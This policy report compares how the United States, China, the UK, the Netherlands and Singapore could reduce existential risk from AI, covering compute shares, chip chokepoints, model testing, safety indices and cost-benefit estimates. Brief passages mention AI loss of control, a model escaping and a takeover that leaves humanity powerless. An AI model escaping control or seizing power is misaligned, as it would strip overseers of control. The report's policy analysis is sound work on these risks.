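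A developer's work can happen outside the country where its parent company is headquartered. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and Stanford HAI lists its models under Google when it counts by organisation. British law applies to the London office, so the UK has more influence over frontier development than its lack of a domestically owned frontier developer suggests, though Google could move the work. Counts of notable models are also imperfect indicators, because Epoch AI picks the models by hand, partly based on how often researchers cite them, and a model counts once for every country where one of its authors works. South Korea had five notable models in 2025 but no frontier developer.

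A country's share of compute indicates how much training it could inspect or stop. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the compute in large clusters of chips and China had 15%. Because the two estimates measure different things, they don't show that China's share fell.

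Epoch AI's newer estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. This is the median of a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate relies on customs records, which smugglers have reason to falsify. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

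Compute can also be located in one country and owned by a company from another. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they have data centres in many countries. Singapore can inspect a data centre that Amazon runs there, but the United States can give orders to Amazon.

The choice of indicator changes the estimated effect of the American law from the previous section, which cut the risk from the developers it covered by 20% and drove a quarter of development abroad. The figures in the table are share × 0.20 × 0.75 (own arithmetic), assuming that the United States and China do all frontier development.

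| Measure of frontier development | American share | Relative cut in global risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reported and expected AI investment, as used earlier | 53% | 8.0% |
| Notable models, 2025 | 62.5% | 9.4% |
| Compute acquired since 2022 | 88% | 13.2% |
| Private investment, 2025 | 96% | 14.4% |

None of these figures directly measures the American share of the risk. Compute is probably the best of them, although companies also use AI chips to serve ordinary customers. A ministry should try the whole range of figures before relying on any one.

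Chokepoints in the chip supply chain make export restrictions possible. American companies such as Nvidia design AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of the leading ones, using machines and materials from other countries. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print tiny circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Japan produces about 90% of the light-sensitive chemicals and certain polymers that chipmakers need, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A country that controls one of these steps can therefore affect the world's supply of compute even if it trains no AI models itself.

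ASML gives the Netherlands influence that its GDP and its 38 public AI contracts don't reflect. If the Dutch government refuses an export licence, the buyer cannot get an EUV machine from anyone else. Export controls on these machines are also harder to evade than controls on chips, because the machines are about the size of a bus and need ASML's engineers to keep them running.

The Netherlands' influence through ASML is slow and imprecise. Refusing to sell a chipmaking machine limits how many chips a factory can make in future but doesn't affect those already in data centres. It also affects careful and reckless AI developers alike if they buy chips from the same factory. Restrictions would reduce sales at ASML, the country's most valuable company, and the Dutch government isn't entirely free to impose them alone because ASML depends on foreign parts, including American ones. Restrictions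 also give buyers a reason to develop alternatives, though this could take many years.

A chokepoint in the chip supply chain can weaken even if no country exploits it. American subsidies since 2020 have encouraged TSMC to build factories in Arizona, though the Council on Foreign Relations expects the American share of leading chip manufacturing to reach only about 28% by 2032. Catching up looks harder for China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips.

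The obvious indicators for research, the numbers of safety researchers and publications, are not very informative. China published more than twice as many papers on responsible AI as the United States in 2025, which CIW calls a sharp reversal from the year before. Responsible AI includes subjects such as fairness and privacy, so most of these papers may have little to do with existential risk. Singapore and Switzerland have the most AI researchers and developers per head, according to Stanford HAI. But a country's contribution to a best-effort good depends on whether one of its teams finds something that nobody else has found, not on its number of researchers per head.

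Government staff who can test frontier models also help write sensible rules. The AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT. CAISI has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that allow it to evaluate their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A government can also test some foreign models without an agreement. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports that CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai released the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone with enough compute can run it.

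Headcounts and agreements don't show whether testers are free to publish what they find. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its test results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* discusses a bill that would establish CAISI in law, partly to protect it from political influence. A smaller institute with a secure mandate might reduce the risk more than a larger one that needs permission to publish.

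### Why building AI and making it safe are different capacities

Building frontier AI takes enormous amounts of capital, chips and electricity, while making it safe takes people who understand how models fail, access to the models, and someone with the authority and willingness to delay a release. US private AI investment in 2025 was about 19,000 times CAISI's operational budget ($285.9 billion ÷ $15 million, own calculation). The UK produced one notable model that year, yet its AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026).

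This comparison is a bit unfair to the United States because it leaves out what American companies spend on safety. The two capacities also overlap. Researchers need to work with a frontier model to learn how it behaves, and the companies that build these models have the most compute for experiments. The UK has partly got around this by hiring from the companies, and its AI Security Institute lists former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff among its leaders. But the UK still needs the developers' cooperation, and Cavanaugh and Singer think it is unclear whether, and on what terms, it will have access to future capabilities.

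A country with leading developers also has the most to lose from restraining them. If a safety law reduced private AI investment by 5%, then on the 2025 figures the United States would lose $14.3 billion, the UK $295 million and Singapore $91 million (own arithmetic). Relative to GDP, the American loss is about six times the British one (0.046% against 0.0074%). These losses give an idea of how much opposition each government would face, but they aren't the true costs to society, since investors would put some of the money into something else. The American law would also reduce the risk by far more, so its higher cost doesn't make it worse value.

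The Netherlands' capacity to lead depends almost entirely on which measure it chooses. A strict Dutch law on training frontier models would achieve very little and cost very little. An export restriction on ASML would affect frontier development abroad, but the cost would fall on one important company.

### Whether only the United States and China matter

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race". Segal also describes the AI world as bipolar, and thinks that if AI systems become able to improve themselves quickly, the middle powers may never catch up. The two-country description is hard to dispute as an account of who builds frontier AI, but other governments may still be able to affect the risk.

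A country can support AI safety research without a large economy or a domestic AI developer. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced the first grants from its Alignment Project, which funds 60 projects on making AI systems do what people intend. Singapore or the Netherlands could afford a similar programme and could pay researchers who live elsewhere. Such projects could succeed without either country overtaking the United States in AI, but American and Chinese developers would still have to adopt the results.

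Testing models also works, within limits. Any government with competent staff can examine models whose weights are public. To examine other models, it needs the developer's permission, and it usually has to leave any fix to the developer.

The Netherlands is the clearest example of a country whose choices can matter even if it acts alone, because restricting exports of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines can reduce the compute available to developers in other countries, whether or not they agree. Taiwan and Japan have comparable positions elsewhere in the chip supply chain. They may find it hard to use this leverage because they depend heavily on trade and, in Taiwan's case, on American protection, but that doesn't mean their choices wouldn't matter.

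Defences against misuse don't depend on where developers are based either. Singapore can monitor diseases and protect its hospitals from cyberattacks whatever other countries do. A country's ability to convene other states depends more on diplomacy than on the indicators in the table.

The claim that only the two leading AI countries, the United States and China, can reduce risk by acting alone is much stronger for regulating domestic developers and banning artificial superintelligence (ASI) than for other measures. A British or Singaporean ban would change almost nothing while both leaders carried on. Middle powers with large enough markets can still attach conditions to market access. A country that controls a chokepoint in the AI supply chain could delay the two leaders, but it could not make either use the extra time for safety.

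## Diplomatic and military indicators, and indices that combine several measures

A government with plenty of money and chips may still fail to persuade anyone abroad, and one that controls a chokepoint may give way as soon as a stronger country threatens it. Diplomatic and military indicators help a ministry judge how likely either outcome is.

The agreements row in the table below comes from the *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese team's ranking of 40 countries. The count covers five items: the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, two texts on military AI, and the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The military figures are rounded estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

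| Indicator | United States | China | United Kingdom | Netherlands | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI effort it has led | Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024 | World AI Conference, yearly | First AI Safety Summit, 2023 | First summit on military AI, 2023 | Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 |
| Agreements and meetings its government joined, out of five | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
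| Formal defence allies | NATO, Japan, South Korea and others | North Korea | NATO | NATO | None |
| Military spending, 2024 | $997bn | $314bn | $82bn | $23bn | $15bn |
| Nuclear warheads, January 2025 | 3,700 | 600 | 225 | 0 | 0 |

### Diplomatic indicators

All five countries have led some initiative, so it is more useful to compare who attended and what they agreed to. In 2023, the United Kingdom got both the United States and China to sign the Bletchley Declaration, and the Netherlands got both to endorse a Call to Action on military AI. China did not join either follow-up text in 2024. Two cases don't prove much, but they fit the common suspicion that it is easier to get rivals to a first meeting than to keep their support afterwards.

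None of these texts is binding. The first binding treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's convention, which the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed in 2024. It doesn't cover national defence, and neither China nor Singapore was among the first signatories. A ministry that counts only agreements requiring signatories to give something up will find few for any country so far.

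Singapore has a record of bringing researchers together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is the second edition of a shared research agenda, with sections on assessing loss-of-control risk and on secure facilities for testing. The first edition drew on researchers from both American and Chinese institutions. This kind of agreement is easier to reach than one between governments, because scientists can agree on what to study without their governments giving anything up. It therefore doesn't show whether Singapore could get the United States and China to accept a limit on training.

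Alliances make some of the seven measures easier and one harder. An ally is more likely to match an export restriction or share intelligence. But Beijing may not regard an American ally as a neutral host, which gives Singapore an advantage over the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. Singapore buys American fighter jets and holds exercises with the Chinese armed forces.

Working relations between Washington and Beijing are harder to judge. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so narrow agreements are possible. According to a 2025 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, the experts behind the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes, seem sincerely concerned about catastrophic risks. The analysis also lists obstacles to their working with Washington, including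 doubts about the future of CAISI and hawkish attitudes in both countries. CAISI's agreements with American developers suggest that its future is now less in doubt.

A government is also more persuasive abroad if it sticks to its own policy at home. The United States did badly on this when it repealed its 2023 order on AI safety. The repeal was the main reason *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) moved the United States from first place to second and China from second to first. The United Kingdom hosted the first safety summit, but in 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the final statement of the Paris summit. In 2024 its governing party also promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but by July 2026 British law still didn't require developers to evaluate them.

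China's policy has been steadier, but consistency only reassures other governments if they can see it. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who rank 195 governments for the consultancy Oxford Insights, complain of limited transparency about what the Chinese government is doing. The Netherlands has an advantage because much of its AI law comes from the EU, and a new Dutch government can't repeal it alone. Singapore rarely reverses its policies, but most of its AI rules are voluntary, so it has promised less. Consistency also doesn't help if a country's policy is to build ASI as fast as possible.

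### Military indicators

Military strength matters mainly for a ban on ASI, which fails if someone abroad builds it instead, and for export restrictions, which a stronger country might punish. A country does not need a strong military to fund research or test models.

The United States spends about 3 times as much on its armed forces as China, 12 times as much as the United Kingdom and 66 times as much as Singapore (own arithmetic). These ratios are an imperfect guide to whether a country could enforce a limit abroad, which requires being able to disable a data centre and then survive the retaliation. Only the United States and China could plausibly do this to each other. British nuclear weapons may deter an attack on Britain, but they are no use for stopping an American or Chinese training run.

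Evidence of exposure to coercion is easier to find. In September 2025, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. Singapore had a milder experience in 2016, when Hong Kong customs officers seized nine of its armoured vehicles on their way home from exercises in Taiwan and held them for two months. The United Kingdom depends on the United States for the missiles that carry its nuclear warheads, so a serious quarrel with Washington about AI would be very awkward.

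These cases show only that pressure can work. The Dutch have kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019 despite Chinese objections. But the United States was pressing them to do so, so this is poor evidence that the Netherlands could resist both countries at once.

A country also needs to know what foreign developers are doing. The United States and the United Kingdom share intelligence through the Five Eyes arrangement with Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Small countries can be good at gathering intelligence too. According to Dutch press reports, Dutch intelligence officers broke into the network of the Russian hacking group Cozy Bear in 2014 and warned the Americans about its attacks. Spies and satellites can probably find a very large data centre, because it needs so much electricity and cooling. It is much harder to find out what the developer is training inside it, or whether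 its researchers have found a way to get the same results with a tenth of the chips.

Military AI programmes make promises of restraint harder to believe. In 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Chinese military doctrine calls for "intelligentised" warfare. A rival aware of these programmes will wonder whether a ban on ASI secretly exempts the armed forces. The EU's AI Act openly exempts military systems, so Dutch companies' obligations under it don't reassure anyone about Dutch military AI.

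Military spending on frontier training is a more useful indicator than military spending on AI in general. A drone that recognises tanks needs far less compute than a frontier model, and a country could buy thousands of such drones while keeping a promise not to build ASI.

### Whether military strength helps

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) contains the best-known argument that a strong state can enforce a limit on AI without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state would act to stop a rival from gaining overwhelming power through artificial superintelligence. It would spy on the project, then covertly sabotage it, then attack its data centres with cyberweapons, and bomb them as a last resort. The rival would hold back because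 it expects this response. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

The threat depends on several conditions holding at once. Suppose a state has a 70% chance of noticing a rival's project in time, a 50% chance of being willing to attack a nuclear power, and a 60% chance that the attack works. The rival then faces a 21% chance of losing its project (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, own arithmetic from assumed figures). A government that expects ASI to determine who runs the world could easily accept that risk, even though it might put off a company making a commercial investment.

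Critics also doubt the analogy. A nuclear test or missile launch is a fairly clear event, whereas nobody knows which training run would be dangerous. A government that fears sabotage may hide its data centres, protect them better or hurry to finish, any of which would make an accident more likely. And if Washington prepares to cripple Chinese data centres while American companies carry on training, Beijing has good reason to think that Washington wants ASI for itself.

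Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that states already have the means and motive for sabotage, so the sensible course is to make the situation more stable. They suggest that governments make clear what would provoke each kind of attack, and build data centres away from cities. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the idea is dangerous, since the danger may exist anyway. It is less convincing on intentions, because a threat to enforce a limit is much more believable as a safety policy if the state making it observes the limit too, and *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for the United States to stay competitive in AI.

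Military strength therefore shouldn't automatically raise a country's score. It helps a state that has accepted the same limit at home and can detect violations abroad, but it may increase the risk if the state is racing. The dispute hardly matters for the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Singapore, because none of them could carry out the threat against either leader.

### The Global Index for AI Safety

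A ministry that doesn't want to collect all this evidence can use a composite index, which combines many indicators into one score. The *Global Index for AI Safety* is the obvious candidate because one of its pillars covers existential risk. A group that included the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) published it on 7 February 2025. The copy saved in Longterm Wiki's *AGILE Index on Global AI Safety Readiness* shows that the publisher's website still carried that edition in March 2026.

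The United States comes first with 76.0, followed by the United Kingdom with 74.6 and China with 72.7. Singapore is sixth with 65.1 and the Netherlands twelfth with 40.2. The scores combine twelve dimensions in six pillars:

| Pillar | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Governance environment | Cybersecurity; AI safety incidents, which lower the score |
| National institutions | AI safety institutes, networks and laboratories |
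| Governance instruments | Laws; technical and policy frameworks |
| Research status | Safety papers; safety patents |
| International participation | Government; industry; academia and civil society |
| Existential safety preemption | Government strategy (60% of the pillar); company strategy (40%) |

None of these measures compute, chokepoints or military power. ASML therefore adds nothing to the Dutch score.

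Zeng's team found no government strategy on existential safety in any of the 40 countries, which is the most important result for existential risk. Every government therefore gets zero for 60% of the last pillar. The rest comes from grades that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave to companies' plans in 2024. Anthropic got the best grade, a D+. On the scale in a later edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025), a D is worth 1 out of 4, so a D would add only 10 points out of 100 to the pillar (0.25 × 40, own arithmetic).

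A high total can hide a low score on existential safety. Zeng and colleagues weight every pillar equally in their wider governance index. If they do the same in the safety index, a country with full marks on five pillars and zero on existential safety would score 83.3 (500 ÷ 6, own arithmetic), which is higher than any country's actual score.

"No strategy" may also be a little harsh, since the UK's AI Security Institute was already studying loss of control. The finding is also becoming outdated, since signatories to the EU's code of practice, which came out later in 2025, are asked to assess loss of control. However, that code is for companies and is not a government plan for responding if a model escapes.

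The participation pillar counts signatures and attendance for ten items, five for governments and five for companies, academics and civil society. The United States has all ten, the United Kingdom nine, Singapore eight, China seven and the Netherlands five. On the government items alone, the Netherlands has four and China two (own count). The Netherlands also hosted the 2023 summit on military AI, but gets the same single tick for it as any country that endorsed the text. Russia's only tick is for the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, an open letter signed by individuals.

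The other pillars have similar problems. The index credits Argentina with a safety institution that is really a security ministry unit for fighting crime with AI. Zeng's team admits that most of the listed laws are about cybersecurity and information security, and the American one is a 2015 act about sharing information on cyberattacks. The Netherlands has no national institute or law on the list, because the index credits the AI Office to the EU and leaves out the AI Act. Five months later, in the wider index, the same team treated the AI Act as a national law in EU countries. Google DeepMind counts as British for its D on existential safety, but the United Kingdom gets a cross for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google signed.

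The safety index shows no obvious sign of favouring China, although a Chinese team produced it with Chinese public money. It ranked China behind both the United States and the United Kingdom. A bigger concern than favouritism is that reasonable people could have made each of these choices differently and produced another ranking.

### How weights change the ranking

Other indices produce different rankings. The *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*, from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives equal weight to capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. The *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025) ranks countries by technological power, and the *Network Readiness Index 2025* covers digital technology generally.

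| Index | United States | China | United Kingdom | Netherlands | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Index for AI Safety*, score | 76.0 | 72.7 | 74.6 | 40.2 | 65.1 |
| Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, score | 77.5 | 71.4 | 45–58 | – | – |
| Iida and colleagues, rank | 1 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Rosenbach and colleagues, rank | 1 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 16 |
| *Network Readiness Index 2025*, rank | 1 | – | 8 | 6 | 3 |

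The United Kingdom is almost level with the United States in the first row and at least 19.5 points behind in the second. The positions differ because the two teams measured different things, although both called the result AI governance or safety.

Even with the same data, two countries can swap places when the weights change. Iida and colleagues rank the Netherlands fourth and China eighth, and publish scores for six pillars. The averages at the bottom are own arithmetic:

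| Pillar | Netherlands | China |
|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 92.0 | 92.5 |
| AI infrastructure | 69.9 | 78.4 |
| Governance | 94.2 | 91.1 |
| Public sector adoption | 94.0 | 49.0 |
| Development and diffusion | 62.5 | 74.7 |
| Resilience | 66.6 | 77.3 |
| **Average of all six** | **79.9** | **77.2** |
| **Average without public sector adoption** | **77.0** | **82.8** |

The Netherlands ranks ahead of China only because its government uses more AI in public services. That is sensible to include when measuring how well a government can harness AI for its citizens, as Iida and colleagues do, but it has almost nothing to do with existential risk. China moves ahead if public sector adoption is given less than about 64% of the weight of each other pillar (own arithmetic). Iida and colleagues think their ranking probably understates China's capabilities.

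Countries with close scores are especially likely to swap places when an index's weights change. In the *Network Readiness Index 2025*, Singapore beats the Netherlands by 75.46 to 75.08, but doubling the weight on governance puts the Netherlands ahead by 77.98 to 77.25 (own arithmetic). In Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), the United States ranks tenth when six layers of the AI economy count equally and third when AI and compute count heavily.

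Some indices let users set the weights. Rosenbach and colleagues give semiconductors 35% of the total, AI 25%, biotechnology 20%, space 15% and quantum technology 5%, but users can change these weights in the online version. This is more honest than publishing a single fixed ranking. The user must still decide how many points of space technology make up for a missing chip industry, and comparable questions about most AI safety measures have no sensible answer.

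The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations trade and development body UNCTAD, advises readers to look at scores, because differences in rank may not reflect differences in capacity. In the safety index, for example, the United Kingdom and China are one place and 1.9 points apart, while the Netherlands and Argentina are one place and 12.3 points apart. Scores don't solve the problem of averaging, however.

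### When one missing capacity is decisive

Suppose that two countries want to test frontier models and stop the release of any that are too dangerous. Each needs four things, which a ministry scores out of 100 (assumed figures, own arithmetic):

| Capacity | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff | 90 | 60 |
| Secure facilities | 90 | 60 |
| Access to unreleased models | 90 | 60 |
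| Legal power to delay a release | 0 | 60 |
| **Average** | **67.5** | **60** |

Country A has the higher average score, but it has no legal power to block a release. If a developer ignores its warning, the dangerous model comes out anyway, however many staff the country has. Country B is mediocre on every measure, but it could stop the release.

One remedy is to multiply the scores instead of adding them. Country A then gets zero, and Country B gets 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.6⁴, own arithmetic). But this works only if every item on the list is necessary. If the ministry added nuclear weapons, which a testing programme doesn't need, the Netherlands and Singapore would get zero.

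Averaging can also hide a capacity that a country has. Rosenbach and colleagues put the Netherlands fourteenth, even though semiconductors have the largest weight in their index and the country has ASML. Their summary lists chipmaking equipment among the critical chokepoints, but names the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea as the dominant countries. A Dutch minister who relied on the ranking would conclude that the Netherlands is too minor a technological power to matter, which is plainly wrong for export restrictions.

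### Choosing the measure before the indicators

A ministry can avoid most of these problems by starting with the measure it is considering. It should write down how the measure is supposed to reduce the risk and which capacities the measure can't work without. For each capacity, it should ask whether the country has enough, which is usually a yes-or-no question. A single "no" rules the measure out unless the government can make up the shortfall or borrow the capacity from an ally. Finer comparisons are useful only for measures that pass this test.

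| Measure | What the country cannot do without | What it can ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Fund safety research | Money, and people who can recognise a good project | Military strength |
| Test models | Specialists, access, and somebody able to act on the results | Share of world compute |
| Regulate domestic developers | Frontier development at home, or a market that developers want; a law that lasts | Number of summits attended |
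| Restrict exports | A chokepoint, and the ability to withstand retaliation | Notable models and AI papers |
| Prohibit ASI development at home | Developers who could otherwise build it, and some way to know what rivals are doing | Public use of AI |
| Convene other states | Working relations with the governments that matter, and a record they trust | Domestic chip production |
| Strengthen defences against misuse | Public health and cybersecurity services, and money for many years | Frontier developers |

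Singapore, for instance, has already convened American and Chinese researchers and so can do it again, but banning ASI there would achieve little because it has no developers for a ban to stop. Singapore could not learn from its score of 65.1 in the *Global Index for AI Safety* which of these two actions would be useful.

Before restricting exports, the Dutch ministry would ask whether buyers still have no alternative to ASML, whether the government could withstand pressure like China's over Nexperia, and whether Washington would help or hinder. It would not need to know how many AI papers Dutch universities publish.

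## What a cut in the risk is worth to one country

Once a ministry has found a measure its country can carry out, it has to decide how much money the result is worth. Shulman and Thornley estimate this value for the United States using the methods that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

They consider global catastrophes, defined as events that kill at least 5 billion people. This definition includes disasters from which humanity later recovers, which are not existential catastrophes, and excludes an AI takeover that leaves everyone alive but powerless, which would be one.

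### The calculation for the United States

The package runs for ten years and covers biological, nuclear and AI risks. The pandemic and biological weapons figures below are this report's own calculations from the yearly costs that Shulman and Thornley give.

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic prevention from the Biden administration's 2023 budget, continued for a second five years | $176.4bn |
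| A network that looks for new pathogens in American waterways and wastewater | $122.4bn |
| A bigger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8bn |
| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10bn |
| Research on AI safety and governance | Up to $10bn |
| **Total** | **$319.6bn** |

To be cautious, they assume a cost of $400 billion. They then work out the benefit in five steps:

1. The package cuts the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 0.001.
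2. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so a catastrophe that kills 5 billion kills at least 5/9 of them. If Americans are as exposed as everyone else, each American's risk of death falls by 0.001 × 5/9, which they round down to 0.00055.
3. With 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 American lives on average (330 million × 0.00055).
4. At a VSL of $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
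5. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% reduces it to $646 billion (1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰).

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost (646 ÷ 400, own arithmetic). Several inputs are deliberately pessimistic. The value of a statistical life is at the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the discount rate is the higher of the two that agencies have to use, and the government is assumed to pay the whole cost on the first day. The calculation also ignores any smaller disasters that the package would prevent.

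Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the effect and use it in two more favourable versions. The last row is this report's own arithmetic and keeps the original 0.1 points.

| Cut in risk | VSL | Discount rate | Benefit | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $7m | 7% | $646bn | 1.6 |
| 0.5 points | $7m | 7% | $3.2tn | "Over 5" (8.1, own arithmetic) |
| 0.5 points | $11.8m | 3% | $8.05tn | Over 20 |
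| 0.1 points | $11.8m | 3% | $1.6tn | 4.0 |

The higher VSL and the lower discount rate together make the benefit about 2.5 times as large. The rest of the improvement, a factor of five, comes from a different judgement about how well the package works.

### The part of the package that concerns AI

AI accounts for only about 3% of the itemised cost. If the AI research achieved nothing and the other measures still cut the risk by 0.1 points, the package would pass by the same margin. The ratios of 1.6 and 20 therefore don't show whether the AI spending is worthwhile on its own.

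About 94% of the money goes to biological risks, and that spending has a separate justification. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, compared with about $30 billion for the biological measures (own arithmetic). Nobody can make a similar argument for AI, because there has been no AI catastrophe whose cost could be estimated.

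A ministry can instead work out how little the AI research would have to achieve. The general formula is:

break-even risk reduction = cost ÷ (population × share killed × VSL × discount factor)

The discount factor is what a dollar of future benefit is worth today, which here is 1 ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = 0.508. For the AI part alone:

$10 billion ÷ (330 million × 5/9 × $7 million × 0.508) = 0.000015

The research would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 1.5 in 100,000, or 0.0015 percentage points (own arithmetic). That is roughly 1/700 of this decade's AI risk, using Ord's figure of 1.05% a decade.

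Spending about $30 per American over ten years would cut each person's risk of death by about 1 in 120,000. Cuts this small also avoid the problem of applying a value of a statistical life (VSL) to risks much larger than the ones it was estimated from.

The break-even changes with the assumptions, but not by enough to alter the conclusion (all figures own arithmetic):

| Assumptions | Break-even for $10 billion |
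|---|---|
| As above | 1.5 in 100,000 |
| VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate | 0.6 in 100,000 |
| The catastrophe kills everyone | 0.9 in 100,000 |
| $50,000 for each year of healthy life saved, instead of a VSL | 4.9 in 100,000 |

The last row uses a threshold that American researchers often cite for medical treatments. Shulman and Thornley consider it arbitrary and out of date. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, they value the 0.1-point cut at $412 billion, barely more than the package's assumed cost. At $50,000, the package would not be worth its cost, though they believe many of its parts would be. Even then, the AI research would need to remove only about 0.5% of the decade's AI risk to justify its cost.

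This is a strong case for paying for research, provided the research has some effect, but a much weaker one for expensive regulation. A law that cost the American economy $500 billion over the decade would have to cut the risk by 0.077 percentage points to justify its cost. The hypothetical American law described earlier would barely do so, since it cut the global risk by 7.5%, which on Ord's figures is 0.079 percentage points this decade (own arithmetic from assumed inputs).

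The formula also leaves out the value of avoiding a future in which AI permanently takes control without killing anyone. People would presumably pay a lot to avoid that, but a VSL measures only what they would pay to avoid death.

### Where the 0.1 points come from

To support the figure of 0.1 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous number of worlds like ours that differ in whatever we are uncertain about. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds. They call this a low bar and say that a full defence would need more detail than they have room for.

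They combine Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a 1.85% chance of a global catastrophe this decade. At that rate, 18 or 19 of 1,000 imagined worlds would suffer one, and the package would have to save one of those. That seems believable for a programme of this size. Their preferred estimate of 0.5 points requires it to save five of them, or about 27% (0.5 ÷ 1.85, own arithmetic), which is a much bolder claim.

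On an online forum, critics of an early version doubted that such guesses would win funding. American regulators have to defend their analyses in public consultations, in White House reviews and often in court. Thornley agreed that speculative estimates are a major problem, but replied that an unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high. That is true of a single guess, but a ministry that ranks twenty proposals by estimated effect and funds the top three will tend to pick those whose supporters guessed too high.

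One critic recommended break-even analysis to get around the problem. For AI research, the break-even point is low enough that someone could be very unsure about the effect and still approve the funding.

Another objection is that a package can pass the break-even test on average even if part of it is a waste of money. Suppose that the first $2 billion of AI research cuts the risk by 3 in 100,000 and the other $8 billion cuts it by 0.5 in 100,000. The full $10 billion passes, but the last $8 billion would need a cut of 1.2 in 100,000 and falls well short (own arithmetic from assumed figures). This could easily happen, since Shulman and Thornley put current spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year, a tenth of what they propose. The break-even formula can test a fixed sum, but choosing the best sum takes a model of how the effect of each extra dollar shrinks as spending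 rises, such as Jones's.

Measures can also make each other less useful. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, followed by a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The combined risk is 1%. Halving either chance cuts that risk by 0.5 percentage points, but then halving the other cuts it by only 0.25 more. Thornley accepted that a more detailed analysis should account for this, but still thought it plausible that each measure would pass a cost-benefit test on its own under less pessimistic assumptions.

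The same critics pointed out that a smaller country gets less from the same cut in risk. A country with a fifth of America's population and a fifth of its VSL would get 1/25 of the benefit. If that country paid for the whole package, even the benefit-cost ratio of 20 would fall to 0.8 (20 ÷ 25, own arithmetic). Thornley answered that such countries could share the cost, which requires other countries to agree.

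### Why catastrophes cannot be appraised one at a time

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a ministry can make the wrong choices by applying the same test to AI first and then to pandemics, nuclear war and every other risk, even if all its estimates are correct.

Their simplest example has two future catastrophes, each of which would halve consumption. People would give up 40% of their consumption to avert either one, but only 60% to avert both, because giving up the first 40% makes further sacrifices hurt more. Suppose averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Considered separately, each is worth averting, since people would give up 40%. But after paying to avert one, they would give up only 33% of what they have left to avert the other, which is less than the 35% it would cost. The country should therefore avert exactly one, even though the two are identical.

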